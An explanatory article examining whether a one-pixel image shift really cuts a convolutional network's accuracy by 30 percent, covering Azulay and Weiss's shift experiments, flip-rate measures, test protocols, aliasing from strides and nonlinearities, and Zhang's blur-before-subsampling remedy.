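# Can a one-pixel shift cut a convolutional network's accuracy by 30 percent? The test and the objections to it

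## What the question is and how a shift test works

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image model that applies the same small filters at every position of a picture. Many people therefore assumed that a CNN would give a dog the same label wherever the dog appeared in the frame. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) tested that assumption on three widely used networks. Its best-known figure, from the 2019 journal version, is that moving an image by one pixel can change a network's answer up to 30 percent of the time.

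Later papers differ in how they report the finding. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) keeps the original meaning, a 30 percent probability that the output changes. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, cite Azulay and Weiss among the evidence that shifts "can drastically alter network classification accuracy", and *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (2020) describes the effect of small translations and rotations in nearly the same words. A reader could easily conclude from this wording that a one-pixel shift cuts a CNN's accuracy by 30 percent, but that is a claim about how often the network is right and needs separate evidence.

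Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, object that the earlier shift experiments either produced images whose statistics were very different from those of the training set or cropped the image, which changed its content as well as its position. If they are right, some of the 30 percent drop comes from the resizing and cropping.

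### How a CNN turns a photo into a label

A colour photo enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter one position along and repeats the calculation. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, with large values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter, for instance at an edge between dark and light.

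A layer applies dozens or hundreds of filters in this way, usually sets the negative sums to zero, and passes its feature maps to the next layer, whose filters therefore respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The filters are learned rather than designed by hand. Training adjusts their weights until the network outputs the right labels.

Most CNNs also shrink the maps by subsampling, to reduce computation. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second position in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the values. According to Mouton and colleagues, the work in a convolutional layer grows as *n*₁ · *s*² · *n*₂ · *m*², where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of maps going in and coming out, *s* is the width of the filter and *m* is the width of the output map. Halving *m* therefore cuts the work to a quarter. Strides multiply through the network, so two layers with a stride of 2 leave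 every fourth position in each direction. By the last layers of InceptionResNetV2, the deepest network in Azulay and Weiss's experiments, the overall factor is 45, so neighbouring values in the final map correspond to positions 45 pixels apart in the input.

The convolutional part of the network outputs a stack of small, coarse maps. ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 reduce each map to its average over all positions, which is called global average pooling. The older VGG16 doesn't average its final maps and instead gives each position a separate weight. In all three networks, the last layer computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Sorting the labels by probability gives a ranking, and the top label is the network's answer.

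### Why people expected the position not to matter

The expectation that CNNs tolerate shifts is as old as the architecture. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a forerunner of today's CNNs in which layers of pattern detectors alternate with layers that tolerate small displacements. The design was meant to recognize patterns regardless of their position, a goal stated in the paper's subtitle. After training, the response of the cells in the last layer was "not affected by the pattern's position at all".

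Similar statements about CNNs were still appearing four decades later. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, quote a 2018 essay by Marcus saying that convolution makes networks "innately capture" translation invariance, and a 2020 paper by Han and colleagues calling the architecture "hard-wired for some translation-invariance". Biscione and Bowers trace the belief partly to confusion between two properties with similar names.

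Shift invariance means that the output stays the same when the input moves. If *f* is the network, *I* the image and *g* a shift, then *f*(*g*(*I*)) = *f*(*I*). Equivariance means that the output moves with the input, or *f*(*g*(*I*)) = *g*(*f*(*I*)). A convolution with no stride is equivariant except at the borders. If a dog in the image moves three pixels to the right, the response to it in the feature map also moves three pixels to the right. The layer is not invariant, because the shift changes the feature map.

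If a feature map merely slides, its average over all positions does not change, so a network of equivariant layers followed by global average pooling should be invariant. Azulay and Weiss point out that this reasoning is sound but leaves out the stride. Mouton and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. The input is a row of ten pixels, and the filter [1, 0, 1] adds each pixel to the one two places further on.

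| Input row | Filter output, every position | Filter output, stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the middle column, the pattern 1 2 1 2 moves one place to the right each time the input does, and its average is 0.75 in all three rows. With a stride of 2, the first row keeps the two ones and the second row keeps the two twos, so the average goes from 0.5 to 1, then returns to 0.5 after another one-pixel shift. In signal processing, this kind of distortion is called aliasing, and it occurs when a system samples a signal too coarsely for its fine detail. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy rises and falls in the same way in a small network for handwritten digits, peaking when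 the shift lines up with the pooling layer's stride and dropping in between.

The usual training method was another reason to expect steady predictions under small shifts. It takes a new random crop of a photo each time the photo is used, so, as Azulay and Weiss note, the network was as likely to be given a particular image as the same image shifted by one pixel. The network might then learn shift invariance from examples, even though its architecture does not guarantee it.

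There is decent evidence that training on objects in varied positions can help a network recognise objects in new places. Biscione and Bowers trained networks to recognise small objects, 50 pixels across, at the left edge of a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, then tested them on the same objects all over the canvas. Networks pretrained on a large photo collection always did better at the new places than the same architectures trained from scratch, and Biscione and Bowers suspected that the random crops used in pretraining were the reason. To check, they pretrained four networks on simple objects scattered over the whole canvas, and in most cases these also scored far above chance. The displacements were large, though, so the experiment concerns recognition in new places more than stability under a tiny shift.

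Gunasekar (2022) found that training with random crops of only 4 pixels made every type of network in the comparison more robust to shifted images. However, *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) states that such training helps with small shifts but does not enforce true invariance.

### What happens to a photo before the network receives it

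The photos in nearly all these tests come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The version in common use has 1,000 categories, some as narrow as "Tibetan terrier" and "golf ball", and a typical category has about 1,300 training photos. The photos vary in shape and size, but a network such as ResNet50 takes an input of exactly 224 by 224 pixels (InceptionResNetV2 takes 299 by 299), so the photos have to be resized or cropped to fit.

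*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) describes the standard routine. A program resizes the photo to 256 by 256 pixels and then cuts out a window of 224 by 224. The window is 32 pixels smaller than the resized photo in each dimension, so it can sit in 33 positions across and 33 down. An ordinary accuracy test uses only the middle one of these 1,089 positions.

The size of a "one-pixel shift" depends on whether the image is resized before or after the window moves. Shifman and Weiss resize first, so the content moves by exactly one pixel of the network's input. In the crop protocol of Azulay and Weiss, the window moves on the original photo, and the crop is then resized. For an input 224 pixels wide, a shift of one source pixel becomes half an input pixel if the window is 448 pixels wide, and more than one input pixel if the window is narrower than 224. Resizing also blends neighbouring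 pixels afresh for each window, so the second input is not simply a shifted copy of the first. Comparing papers therefore requires knowing whether each one shifted the image by a source pixel or an input pixel.

### Three ways to move an image by one pixel

A toy example uses a photo with four rows and six columns of pixels, each represented by a letter, and a network whose input is four by four pixels.

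```
a b c d e f
g h i j k l
m n o p q r
s t u v w x
```

The crop protocol cuts a window out of the photo and then moves the window. The embedding protocol shrinks the whole photo and moves the small picture around a larger canvas. A circular shift takes a single window and rotates its columns. In the example below, each method moves the content one place to the left. The shrunken photo has two rows of three pixels, shown as digits (1 is the average of a, b, g and h, and so on), and the dots are black canvas. The crop in this example needs no resizing.

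```
                   before         after

crop               b c d e        c d e f
                   h i j k        i j k l
                   n o p q        o p q r
                   t u v w        u v w x

embedding          . . . .        . . . .
                   . 1 2 3        1 2 3 .
                   . 4 5 6        4 5 6 .
                   . . . .        . . . .

circular           b c d e        c d e b
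                   h i j k        i j k h
                   n o p q        o p q n
                   t u v w        u v w t
```

When the crop window moves one pixel to the right, the column b h n t drops out on the left and the column f l r x comes in on the right. Shifman and Weiss call such shifts realistic, since a camera that turns by a small angle also loses a sliver of the scene on one side and gains a sliver on the other. In an input 224 pixels wide, the sliver is one column, less than half a percent of the picture. It could contain something that matters, but both pairs of researchers guarded against the obvious case, cutting off part of the labelled object, by using only windows that kept the object whole.

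Embedding loses nothing as long as the small picture stays on the canvas. All six digits are there before and after the shift, and only the margins change, wider on one side and narrower on the other. However, the result is an image that no camera would produce, a small photo in an artificial frame. The objects also come out smaller than they usually are in training photos. Azulay and Weiss used a plain black canvas in some runs, and in others they filled the space around the photo by inpainting, which makes up plausible pixels from the ones nearby.

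In the circular version, the column that falls off the left edge comes back on the right, so the network receives the same pixels in a new order. Because no pixels are added or lost, this is mathematically the simplest of the three versions, and designers of shift-invariant networks can prove guarantees about it. It also creates a seam between columns that were not adjacent in the photo. In the last block above, column b h n t now stands beside e k q w. In a real picture, that might put a strip of wall from the left edge next to a tree on the right.

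### The measures

A shift test produces a pair of outputs for each image, one from before the shift and one from after, and researchers summarize these pairs as a single number in several ways. The flip rate is the share of images whose top-ranked label changes after the shift, whether or not either label is right. Azulay and Weiss write it as P(top-1 change). *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) and others report its complement, consistency, so a flip rate of 6 percent is a consistency of 94 percent. The mean absolute change is how much, on average, the shift raises or lowers the probability of the original top label, so a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 counts as 0.15.

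Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose top-ranked label is correct. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every shift in a given set, such as all shifts of up to one pixel in any direction. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) calls this adversarial accuracy.

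## The case that a one-pixel shift often changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss posted their paper as a preprint in 2018 and published a revised version in 2019. They revised the experiments more than the argument. In the preprint, they moved each picture through a long series of positions and looked for sudden changes. In the journal version, they compared pairs of images that differed by a single step. Both versions give a figure close to 30 percent, but the figures measure different things.

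### The 2018 sweep

The preprint's main experiment used 200 random photos from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 labelled pictures outside the training set. Azulay and Weiss shrank each photo, placed it on a larger canvas and filled the surrounding space by inpainting. They then moved the photo vertically, one input pixel at a time, and recorded how VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 ranked the correct label at every position.

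The rank often jumped during the sweep, whereas it would have stayed the same if position made no difference. Azulay and Weiss called the output "jagged" when a one-pixel step moved the correct label into or out of the network's top five. About 28 percent of the images were jagged for ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, and fewer for VGG16. (With 200 images, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.) *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) explains that the ImageNet competition used the same cutoff, ranking entrants by how often the correct label was missing from the top five.

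VGG16, the steadiest of the three networks, was also the least accurate. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary test images is 71.5 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for ResNet50 and 80.4 percent for InceptionResNetV2. Azulay and Weiss concluded in 2018 that the failures were more frequent in more modern networks, but their 2019 results complicate that pattern.

### Why 28 percent jagged is not a 28 percent flip rate

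The 28 percent is a share of images, and each image was tested at many one-pixel steps. For example, a picture 100 pixels tall moving down a canvas 224 pixels tall can occupy 125 positions, which makes 124 steps. A hundred such images go through 12,400 steps in total, and 28 of the images would count as jagged even if the correct label entered or left the network's top five guesses only once for each. The chance of such a change at any given step could be as low as 28 in 12,400, or 0.23 percent. It could also be far higher, because an image with forty such changes still counts only once.

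The two measures also respond to different events. Let *t*ᵢ be the top label at position *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the correct label is in the top five there and 0 if it isn't. For one image and a sweep of *N* steps:

- The flip rate per step is (1/*N*) · Σ [*t*ᵢ ≠ *t*ᵢ₋₁], where the bracket is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match.
- The number of crossings is Σ |*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁|, and the image is jagged if this sum is at least 1.

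Suppose a photo shows a kuvasz, a large white dog that looks much like a Great Pyrenees.

| Position | Top label | Rank of "kuvasz" | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kuvasz | 1 | |
| 1 | Great Pyrenees | 2 | flip |
| 2 | Great Pyrenees | 6 | crossing |
| 3 | Great Pyrenees | 4 | crossing |
| 4 | kuvasz | 1 | flip |

Two of the four steps change the network's answer, so the flip rate is 50 percent. The other two move the correct label into or out of the top five, which makes the image jagged. No step does both. So the 28 percent from 2018 can't be used to estimate how often a single one-pixel shift changes the answer, even though it happens to be close to a later estimate of that rate.

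### Crops and a film clip

Shrinking a photo and surrounding it with invented pixels might itself cause errors, regardless of the shift. Azulay and Weiss therefore ran a second test without the invented pixels. They cut two windows out of the same photo, one pixel apart, both containing the object's bounding box, the rectangle that marks the labelled object in ImageNet's annotations. The networks still gave different answers for some of these pairs.

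In a related test in the preprint's supplement, Azulay and Weiss resized each photo so that its longer side measured 400 pixels, cut out a random window at exactly the network's input size, and cut a second window one pixel to the side. Because the resizing came first, the content moved by exactly one input pixel. The answer changed for between 5 and 10 percent of the pairs. Azulay and Weiss stressed that this procedure closely resembles how the networks were trained, which makes this result the hardest of theirs to attribute to unusual inputs. The rate rose when they added random noise to the photo before cutting, with the same noise for both windows.

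They also tested natural motion, using a video of a bear. They cropped every frame to a square that kept the bear visible throughout, resized the frames to 299 by 299 pixels and passed them to InceptionResNetV2. The bear barely moves from one frame to the next, yet the probability of the correct label rises and falls abruptly. One clip can't show how common this is, but it does show that the network's output can be unstable on footage with no artificial canvas and no moving crop window.

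### The four protocols of 2019

For the journal version, Azulay and Weiss replaced the sweep with a simpler design. They took 1,000 random validation photos and six pretrained networks from the software packages Keras and PyTorch. They used four protocols, each of which turned a photo into two nearly identical inputs, and checked whether the network's answer differed between them.

In the crop protocol, Azulay and Weiss took a random crop of a photo and a second crop shifted by one source pixel, then resized both to the network's input size. They chose the crop size the way *Going Deeper with Convolutions* recommends for training, which is to draw the crop's area uniformly from 8 to 100 percent of the photo's area.

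This recipe makes the size of the shift vary from image to image. In a photo of 500 by 375 pixels, a square window covering 8 percent of the area is about 122 pixels wide. Enlarging it to 224 pixels turns a shift of one source pixel into 1.8 input pixels. The largest possible square is 375 pixels wide, and reducing it to 224 turns the same shift into 0.6 input pixels. The shift is exactly one input pixel when the window is 224 pixels wide, which is about 27 percent of the photo's area. Most windows are larger than that, so most shifts in a photo of this size are less than one input pixel.

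In the black embedding protocol, Azulay and Weiss shrank the whole photo to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it at a random spot on a black canvas of the network's input size, and moved it by one input pixel. A 4:3 photo shrinks to about 133 by 100 pixels and covers roughly a quarter of a 224-by-224-pixel canvas.

The third protocol repeats the second but fills in the black part of the canvas. A simple inpainting routine replaces each black pixel with a weighted average of nearby photo pixels, so the photo fades into a blur instead of ending at a hard black border.

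The last protocol keeps the small picture in place on the filled-in canvas and changes its size by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101. Azulay and Weiss included it because their claim concerned small transformations in general, and an object also changes size in the frame whenever a camera moves towards it.

They summarized each protocol with two numbers, the flip rate and the mean absolute change. The second is useful because the flip rate doesn't measure how much the probabilities change. If a network gives "kuvasz" a probability of 0.41 and "Great Pyrenees" 0.40, a tiny disturbance is enough to swap them, and the swap counts as a full failure. If the top label falls from 0.90 to 0.55 but stays first, no flip is counted. The mean absolute change is small in the first case and large in the second.

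### Where the 30 percent comes from

In this table, the least steady combination of network and protocol has a flip rate almost six times that of the steadiest.

| Network | Crop | Black embedding |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch networks, including ResNet50 | 6–7% | 18–20% |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% |

The famous 30 percent figure comes from embedding. With a black canvas, the Keras version of ResNet50 changed its answer for 29 percent of the images. No network in the table comes near 30 percent on crops. In every row, the rate with the black canvas is at least double the rate on crops, and for the PyTorch networks it is roughly triple. Filling in the canvas doesn't eliminate the problem. In the preprint, Azulay and Weiss measured flip rates on 1,000 images with a filled-in canvas. For pictures about 100 pixels wide, the more modern networks changed their answer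 almost 30 percent of the time, whether the picture moved or changed size by one pixel.

The size of the shift on the network's input explains little of the gap between the two protocols' flip rates. The embedding protocol does shift the photo further in source pixels, because shrinking it from 375 pixels to 100 makes one input pixel correspond to almost four source pixels, while the crop protocol moves the window by only one. But the preprint's supplementary crop test moved the content by exactly one input pixel, as the embedding protocol does, and its flip rates of 5 to 10 percent are still well below 29. The small picture and its artificial surroundings are likelier causes.

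The table also shows a difference between two versions of ResNet50 that has nothing to do with the canvas. The Keras version changes its answer on 14 percent of the crops, and the PyTorch version on 6 or 7 percent. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since with 1,000 images the standard error on a rate of 14 percent is about one percentage point. Both versions have the same basic architecture, but Keras and PyTorch distribute separately trained weights. The 14 percent rate therefore applies to one trained network rather than to the architecture as a whole.

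This also weakens the 2018 conclusion that newer networks are less stable. The Keras results fit that conclusion, since ResNet50 changes its answer more than twice as often as VGG16 under both protocols. But the rates for the PyTorch networks are all within two percentage points of one another on the black canvas. If depth or newer design were the main cause, the difference should have appeared in both packages.

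More recent crop tests gave results close to the lower figures. When Shifman and Weiss moved a crop by one input pixel in 2024, ResNet50 changed its label for 5.5 percent of the images. DINOv2, a newer model trained on far more images, changed its label for 2.4 percent. Larger shifts can cause more changes. In *Alias-Free ViT*, a small vision transformer (a newer type of image model) changed its answer for 16.3 percent of the images after a random circular shift, which can be longer than one pixel.

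Other researchers also adopted the flip rate, sometimes interpreting it differently. Mouton and colleagues credit Azulay and Weiss with the measure and say it "purely measures a change in prediction accuracy". That is a fair description of their own experiments, because they kept only images that every network they compared had labelled correctly before the shift, so any change of label was from right to wrong. Azulay and Weiss, however, drew their 1,000 photos at random and included those the network had already got wrong.

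### A shift that nobody searched for

By 2018, researchers had known for years that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network. The altered images are called adversarial examples, and attackers usually find them by searching for the most damaging change. A successful search doesn't show how often the network would fail by accident. Azulay and Weiss argue that the failures they found need no search. They chose the shift before looking at the network's output, applied it to random photos, and counted how many answers changed. The resulting rate estimates how often an ordinary shift of that kind changes the answer, and such shifts happen whenever a hand-held camera moves.

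By contrast, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 input pixels in each direction in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They tried 775 combinations on every image (five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles) and counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of them. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 76 to 31 percent. This drop of 45 percentage points reflects the worst of 775 attempts per image, most of them involving much larger movements than one pixel.

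Engstrom and colleagues also report in the same paper that small random transformations, chosen without any search, can reduce accuracy by up to 30 percent. This figure does measure accuracy, but the transformations combine rotations with shifts of many pixels. A reader who merges the two papers could conclude that a one-pixel shift reduces accuracy by 30 percent, which neither paper reports.

Shifman and Weiss measured how often a random one-pixel shift changes the label and how often an adversary can find a one-pixel shift that does. For ResNet50, the rates are 5.5 percent for a random shift and about 14 percent for an adversary. For DINOv2, they are 2.4 percent and just under 7 percent. Choosing the shift more than doubles the failure rate, but a random shift is enough for a sizeable share of the failures.

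The argument also depends on people not noticing the change. Two crops of a photo that lie one pixel apart look identical to the eye, and nobody would label them differently. For the preprint, Azulay and Weiss had three people label 200 images in which the photo was shrunk and placed at a random position on a filled-in canvas, and their performance didn't suffer. This supports the claim that the embedded pictures remain easy to recognize. A changed answer would matter less if they weren't. However, the sample was small, and the test measured recognition across sizes and positions, not whether people can detect a one-pixel shift.

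### Full and partial invariance

Azulay and Weiss distinguish full from partial shift invariance, which answers a possible objection that a CNN is close enough to invariant if it keeps its answer for 95 percent of crops. A network is fully shift-invariant if its output stays the same when any image is shifted, including noise, drawings and objects absent from its training data. It is partially invariant if this holds only for some images, particularly those in the training set or similar to it. Full invariance would come from the architecture, and Azulay and Weiss give a CNN without subsampling as an example. A network can learn partial invariance from its training data.

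Full invariance is a claim about all images, so one counterexample refutes it. The black embedding protocol tests this claim better than the crop protocol, although its pictures look odd, because its second image is just the first one moved by a pixel on a uniform background. In the crop protocol, a fully invariant network could in principle still respond to the new content at the edge. The 11 percent figure for VGG16 and the 29 percent figure for ResNet50 each refute the belief that these networks ignore position by design.

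Invariance to shifts is a matter of degree, and flip rates help measure it, but they depend on which images the experimenter chooses. The same network can have a flip rate of 5 percent on ordinary crops and 11 percent on small pictures in a black frame, and neither is its "real" sensitivity to shifts. Azulay and Weiss expected this kind of gap. If most of the invariance in a modern CNN is learned, the network should be steadiest on images that look like its training photos and less steady as images depart from them.

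## Why subsampling makes a network sensitive to small shifts

The flip rate depends on the images, but Azulay and Weiss trace the sensitivity itself to the strides inside the network. If they are right, the choice of test can raise or lower the flip rate but can't cause the sensitivity by itself, and a network rebuilt to correct the problem with its strides should keep its answers when the same images are shifted. Researchers have since built such networks, so their results can test the explanation.

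### A detector that works only on even pixels

Suppose one feature map in a network detects dogs' noses. It is 1 at the exact position of a nose and 0 everywhere else. The network then applies a stride of 2, which keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 of a row of eight.

| Nose at position | Full map | Sum | After stride 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
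| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

The sum over the full map is always 1. After subsampling, it is 1 when the nose is on an even pixel and 0 when the nose is on an odd one. Global pooling can't fix this, because subsampling has already removed the nose from the map.

A less precise detector avoids the problem. Suppose it outputs 1 at the nose and 0.5 at the positions on either side. With the nose at position 2, the stride keeps the 1 and drops both 0.5s. With the nose at position 3, it drops the 1 and keeps both 0.5s. The sum is 1 in both cases, although the individual values change.

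Azulay and Weiss quote a 1992 paper by Simoncelli and colleagues, which pointed out that a system with subsampling can be strictly invariant only to shifts that are multiples of its subsampling factor. In the journal version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss give this factor as 60 for InceptionResNetV2, higher than the 45 mentioned earlier. With a factor of 60, only one in 3,600 (60 × 60) two-dimensional shifts is a multiple of 60 both horizontally and vertically, and a one-pixel shift is not one of them.

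### The sampling theorem and shiftable responses

The sampling theorem sets out when subsampling is harmless. Any signal is a mixture of slow and fast ripples. Evenly spaced samples determine the signal completely if there are more than two per cycle of its fastest ripple. With a stride of 2, the samples are two positions apart, so the fastest ripple must take more than four positions to repeat.

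When the network subsamples a faster ripple, the result can be indistinguishable from a flat signal. The row 1 0 1 0 1 0 repeats every two positions, so a stride of 2 turns it into 1 1 1 or 0 0 0, depending on where the sampling starts. This is called aliasing, and it affects the precise nose detector because a lone spike contains ripples of every speed.

Azulay and Weiss use the term "shiftable" for a response that subsampling doesn't damage in this way. Let *r*(*x*) be the response at position *x* before subsampling, and let *x*ᵢ be the positions that the stride keeps. The response is shiftable if the kept values are enough to fill in all the others:

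*r*(*x*) = Σᵢ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) · *r*(*x*ᵢ) for every *x*

Here *B* is a fixed interpolation curve that sets how much each kept value contributes to the positions around it. By the sampling theorem, a response is shiftable if its spatial frequencies are low enough for the stride.

Global pooling of a shiftable response is shift invariant, and the proof is short. Before subsampling, a shift of the image only slides the response along, so the total Σₓ *r*(*x*) stays the same. Substituting the definition into this total gives

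Σₓ *r*(*x*) = Σₓ Σᵢ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) · *r*(*x*ᵢ) = Σᵢ *r*(*x*ᵢ) · Σₓ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) = *K* · Σᵢ *r*(*x*ᵢ)

The inner sum in the third expression adds up the whole curve *B*, which gives the same number *K* wherever the curve is centred. The sum over the kept positions is therefore the full total divided by *K*. Since the full total doesn't change with the shift, neither does the pooled sum. For a stride of 2 in one dimension, *K* is 2. In the less precise nose detector, for example, the full map adds up to 2 and the subsampled map adds up to 1.

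The proof assumes that nothing enters or leaves the image at its edges. It also requires global pooling, which VGG16 lacks, so VGG16 would not be invariant even if its feature maps were perfectly shiftable. Azulay and Weiss extend the result to transformations that move different parts of the image by different amounts, as long as everything that affects a given detector moves together.

### Why blurring is not enough after a nonlinearity

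The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling, which removes fast ripples. This is enough in a linear system, because linear operations can strengthen or weaken the ripples already in a signal but can't add new ones. If CNNs were linear, blurring the input image once, strongly enough for the network's overall subsampling factor, would make every later layer shiftable.

CNNs also contain nonlinear steps, most commonly the ReLU, which adds a learned constant called the bias to each value and then sets negative results to zero. Cutting a smooth curve off at zero leaves a sharp corner, which contains fast ripples. Azulay and Weiss demonstrate the effect with a single spike and a copy of it shifted by one position.

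| Step | Signal | Sum | Shifted signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single spike | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| After stride 2 | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| After a ReLU with threshold 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

The blur replaces each spike with the five weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The stride then keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values. In the first signal it keeps the two 4s, and in the second it keeps the 1, the 6 and the other 1. Both sets add up to 8 because the filter's alternate weights have equal sums (1 + 6 + 1 = 4 + 4), so at this stage the shift has not changed the total.

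The ReLU, however, acts on each value separately. No value in the first signal exceeds 5, so the whole signal becomes zero, while the second signal, which differs only by a one-position shift, keeps its 6. An ordinary ReLU would subtract 5 and output 1 rather than the printed 6, but the second signal would still be nonzero.

This five-weight filter only weakens fast ripples, but even with a stronger filter, a shift can change the result once a ReLU is applied. Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with an ideal filter, which removes every ripple too fast for the stride and leaves the rest untouched. After sampling, the first signal is a single 1 among zeros. The shifted signal has two central values of about 0.64, with smaller positive and negative values on either side. Both signals sum to 1, but a ReLU with a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first signal's peak and sets the second signal to zero.

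The example shows that aliasing can return after a blur, but it doesn't show how often that happens in a trained network. With a threshold of 0 instead of 5, the ReLU would have left the blurred signals unchanged and both sums at 8. Azulay and Weiss note that the outcome depends on the weights and biases the network has learned. Training could in principle produce filters smooth enough to avoid the problem.

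### Where trained networks lose their stability

To measure the effect of depth, Azulay and Weiss trained new classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers in their three pretrained networks, then tested them with the crop protocol. In InceptionResNetV2, a classifier can use the output of any of the first 133 of the 134 layers. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5 percent of the time for classifiers that used early layers, and more often for those that used deeper layers.

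The aliasing explanation predicts this. Deep layers have more accumulated stride than early ones, but they also come after more nonlinearities and respond to more specialized patterns, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, located the loss more precisely, using a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. The network shrinks its maps by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Max-pooling with a stride of 2 is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. Zhang measured the maps before and after each of these two operations.

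The feature maps moved exactly with the image through the first max operation. After the first subsampling, they did so only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further subsampling doubled that number. The shifts were circular, so the maps could not have stopped moving with the image because of new content at a crop edge.

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, the accuracy of a small digit-recognition network peaked at every second pixel of shift when the pooling windows were two pixels wide, every third pixel when they were three wide, and every fourth when they were four wide. These peaks fit the same explanation, because an unfamiliar background or a cut-off object would not produce peaks whose spacing matches the pooling size.

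In a more direct test, Azulay and Weiss trained two similar networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80 percent accurate, but the network without subsampling never changed its answer after a shift. This held even for shrunken pictures on a black canvas, at sizes absent from its training data. Shifting a small picture within a black frame therefore isn't enough by itself to change a network's answer.

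Eighty percent is a modest score on CIFAR-10, where Zhang's VGG networks exceed 93 percent, so this result doesn't show that a leading network could do without strides. Keeping every position would also take far more computation. Zhang estimates 4 times as much in the second block of a VGG network, and 16, 64 and 256 times as much in the next three.

### Blurring before every stride

Zhang's remedy, which takes less computation, keeps the stride and adds a small blur just before it. In the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, with the right end joined to the left, the maximum over each pair of neighbours is 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. Keeping every second value gives 0 1 0 1 when starting from the first and 1 1 1 1 when starting from the second, with averages of 0.5 and 1. If a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ comes first, the two results are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which both average 0.75.

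The same change works for convolutions with a stride. The layer first calculates its output at every position and applies the ReLU, then blurs and subsamples the result. Zhang retrained several standard ImageNet networks with these blur layers. The table gives the results for the five-weight filter from Azulay and Weiss's example.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy, before → after | Consistency, before → after |
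|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 → 56.6% | 78.2 → 82.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6 → 72.3% | 88.5 → 90.2% |
| ResNet18 | 69.7 → 71.4% | 85.1 → 88.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.2 → 77.0% | 89.2 → 91.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 → 75.0% | 88.8 → 90.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 → 72.5% | 86.5 → 87.8% |

Consistency here is how often two randomly shifted crops of the same photo get the same label. The shifts can be much larger than one pixel, so these figures aren't comparable with the one-pixel flip rates. For ResNet50, the share of disagreements fell from 10.8 to 8.7 percent, or by about a fifth. It fell by a similar proportion, from 4.9 to 3.8 percent, on short clips in which the picture moved slightly from frame to frame.

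Accuracy didn't fall in any of these networks and usually rose a little. Zhang had expected it to fall, since blurring discards information, and suggests that the blur acts as regularization, a constraint that helps a network generalize.

On CIFAR-10, the blur layers helped much more. In a VGG network trained without shifted images, a seven-weight blur filter raised consistency from 88.1 to 98.1 percent. Training on shifted images without any blur raised it almost as much, to 96.6 percent, and the two together reached 98.8 percent. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights as well, consistency fell, in one case from 98.4 to 97.3 percent. Zhang attributes the drop to the fact that nothing in the training explicitly rewards invariance.

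Azulay and Weiss then ran their own protocols on three of Zhang's ImageNet networks. When they embedded a photo at a size unlike those in training, a one-pixel shift still changed the network's answer about 15 percent of the time. The ordinary PyTorch networks had changed their answers for 18 to 20 percent of the pictures with a black canvas, so the improvement is again roughly a fifth. Even on crops, the rate reached 20 percent for photos unlike the training images, a pattern related to photographer's bias.

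Azulay and Weiss attribute the remaining flips to the nonlinearities after each blur. That is plausible, but Zhang's design also allows aliasing in two other ways. To save computation, Zhang put no blur before the first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet. His small blur filters also let some high frequencies through. We can't tell from the retest how much each of the three causes contributed.

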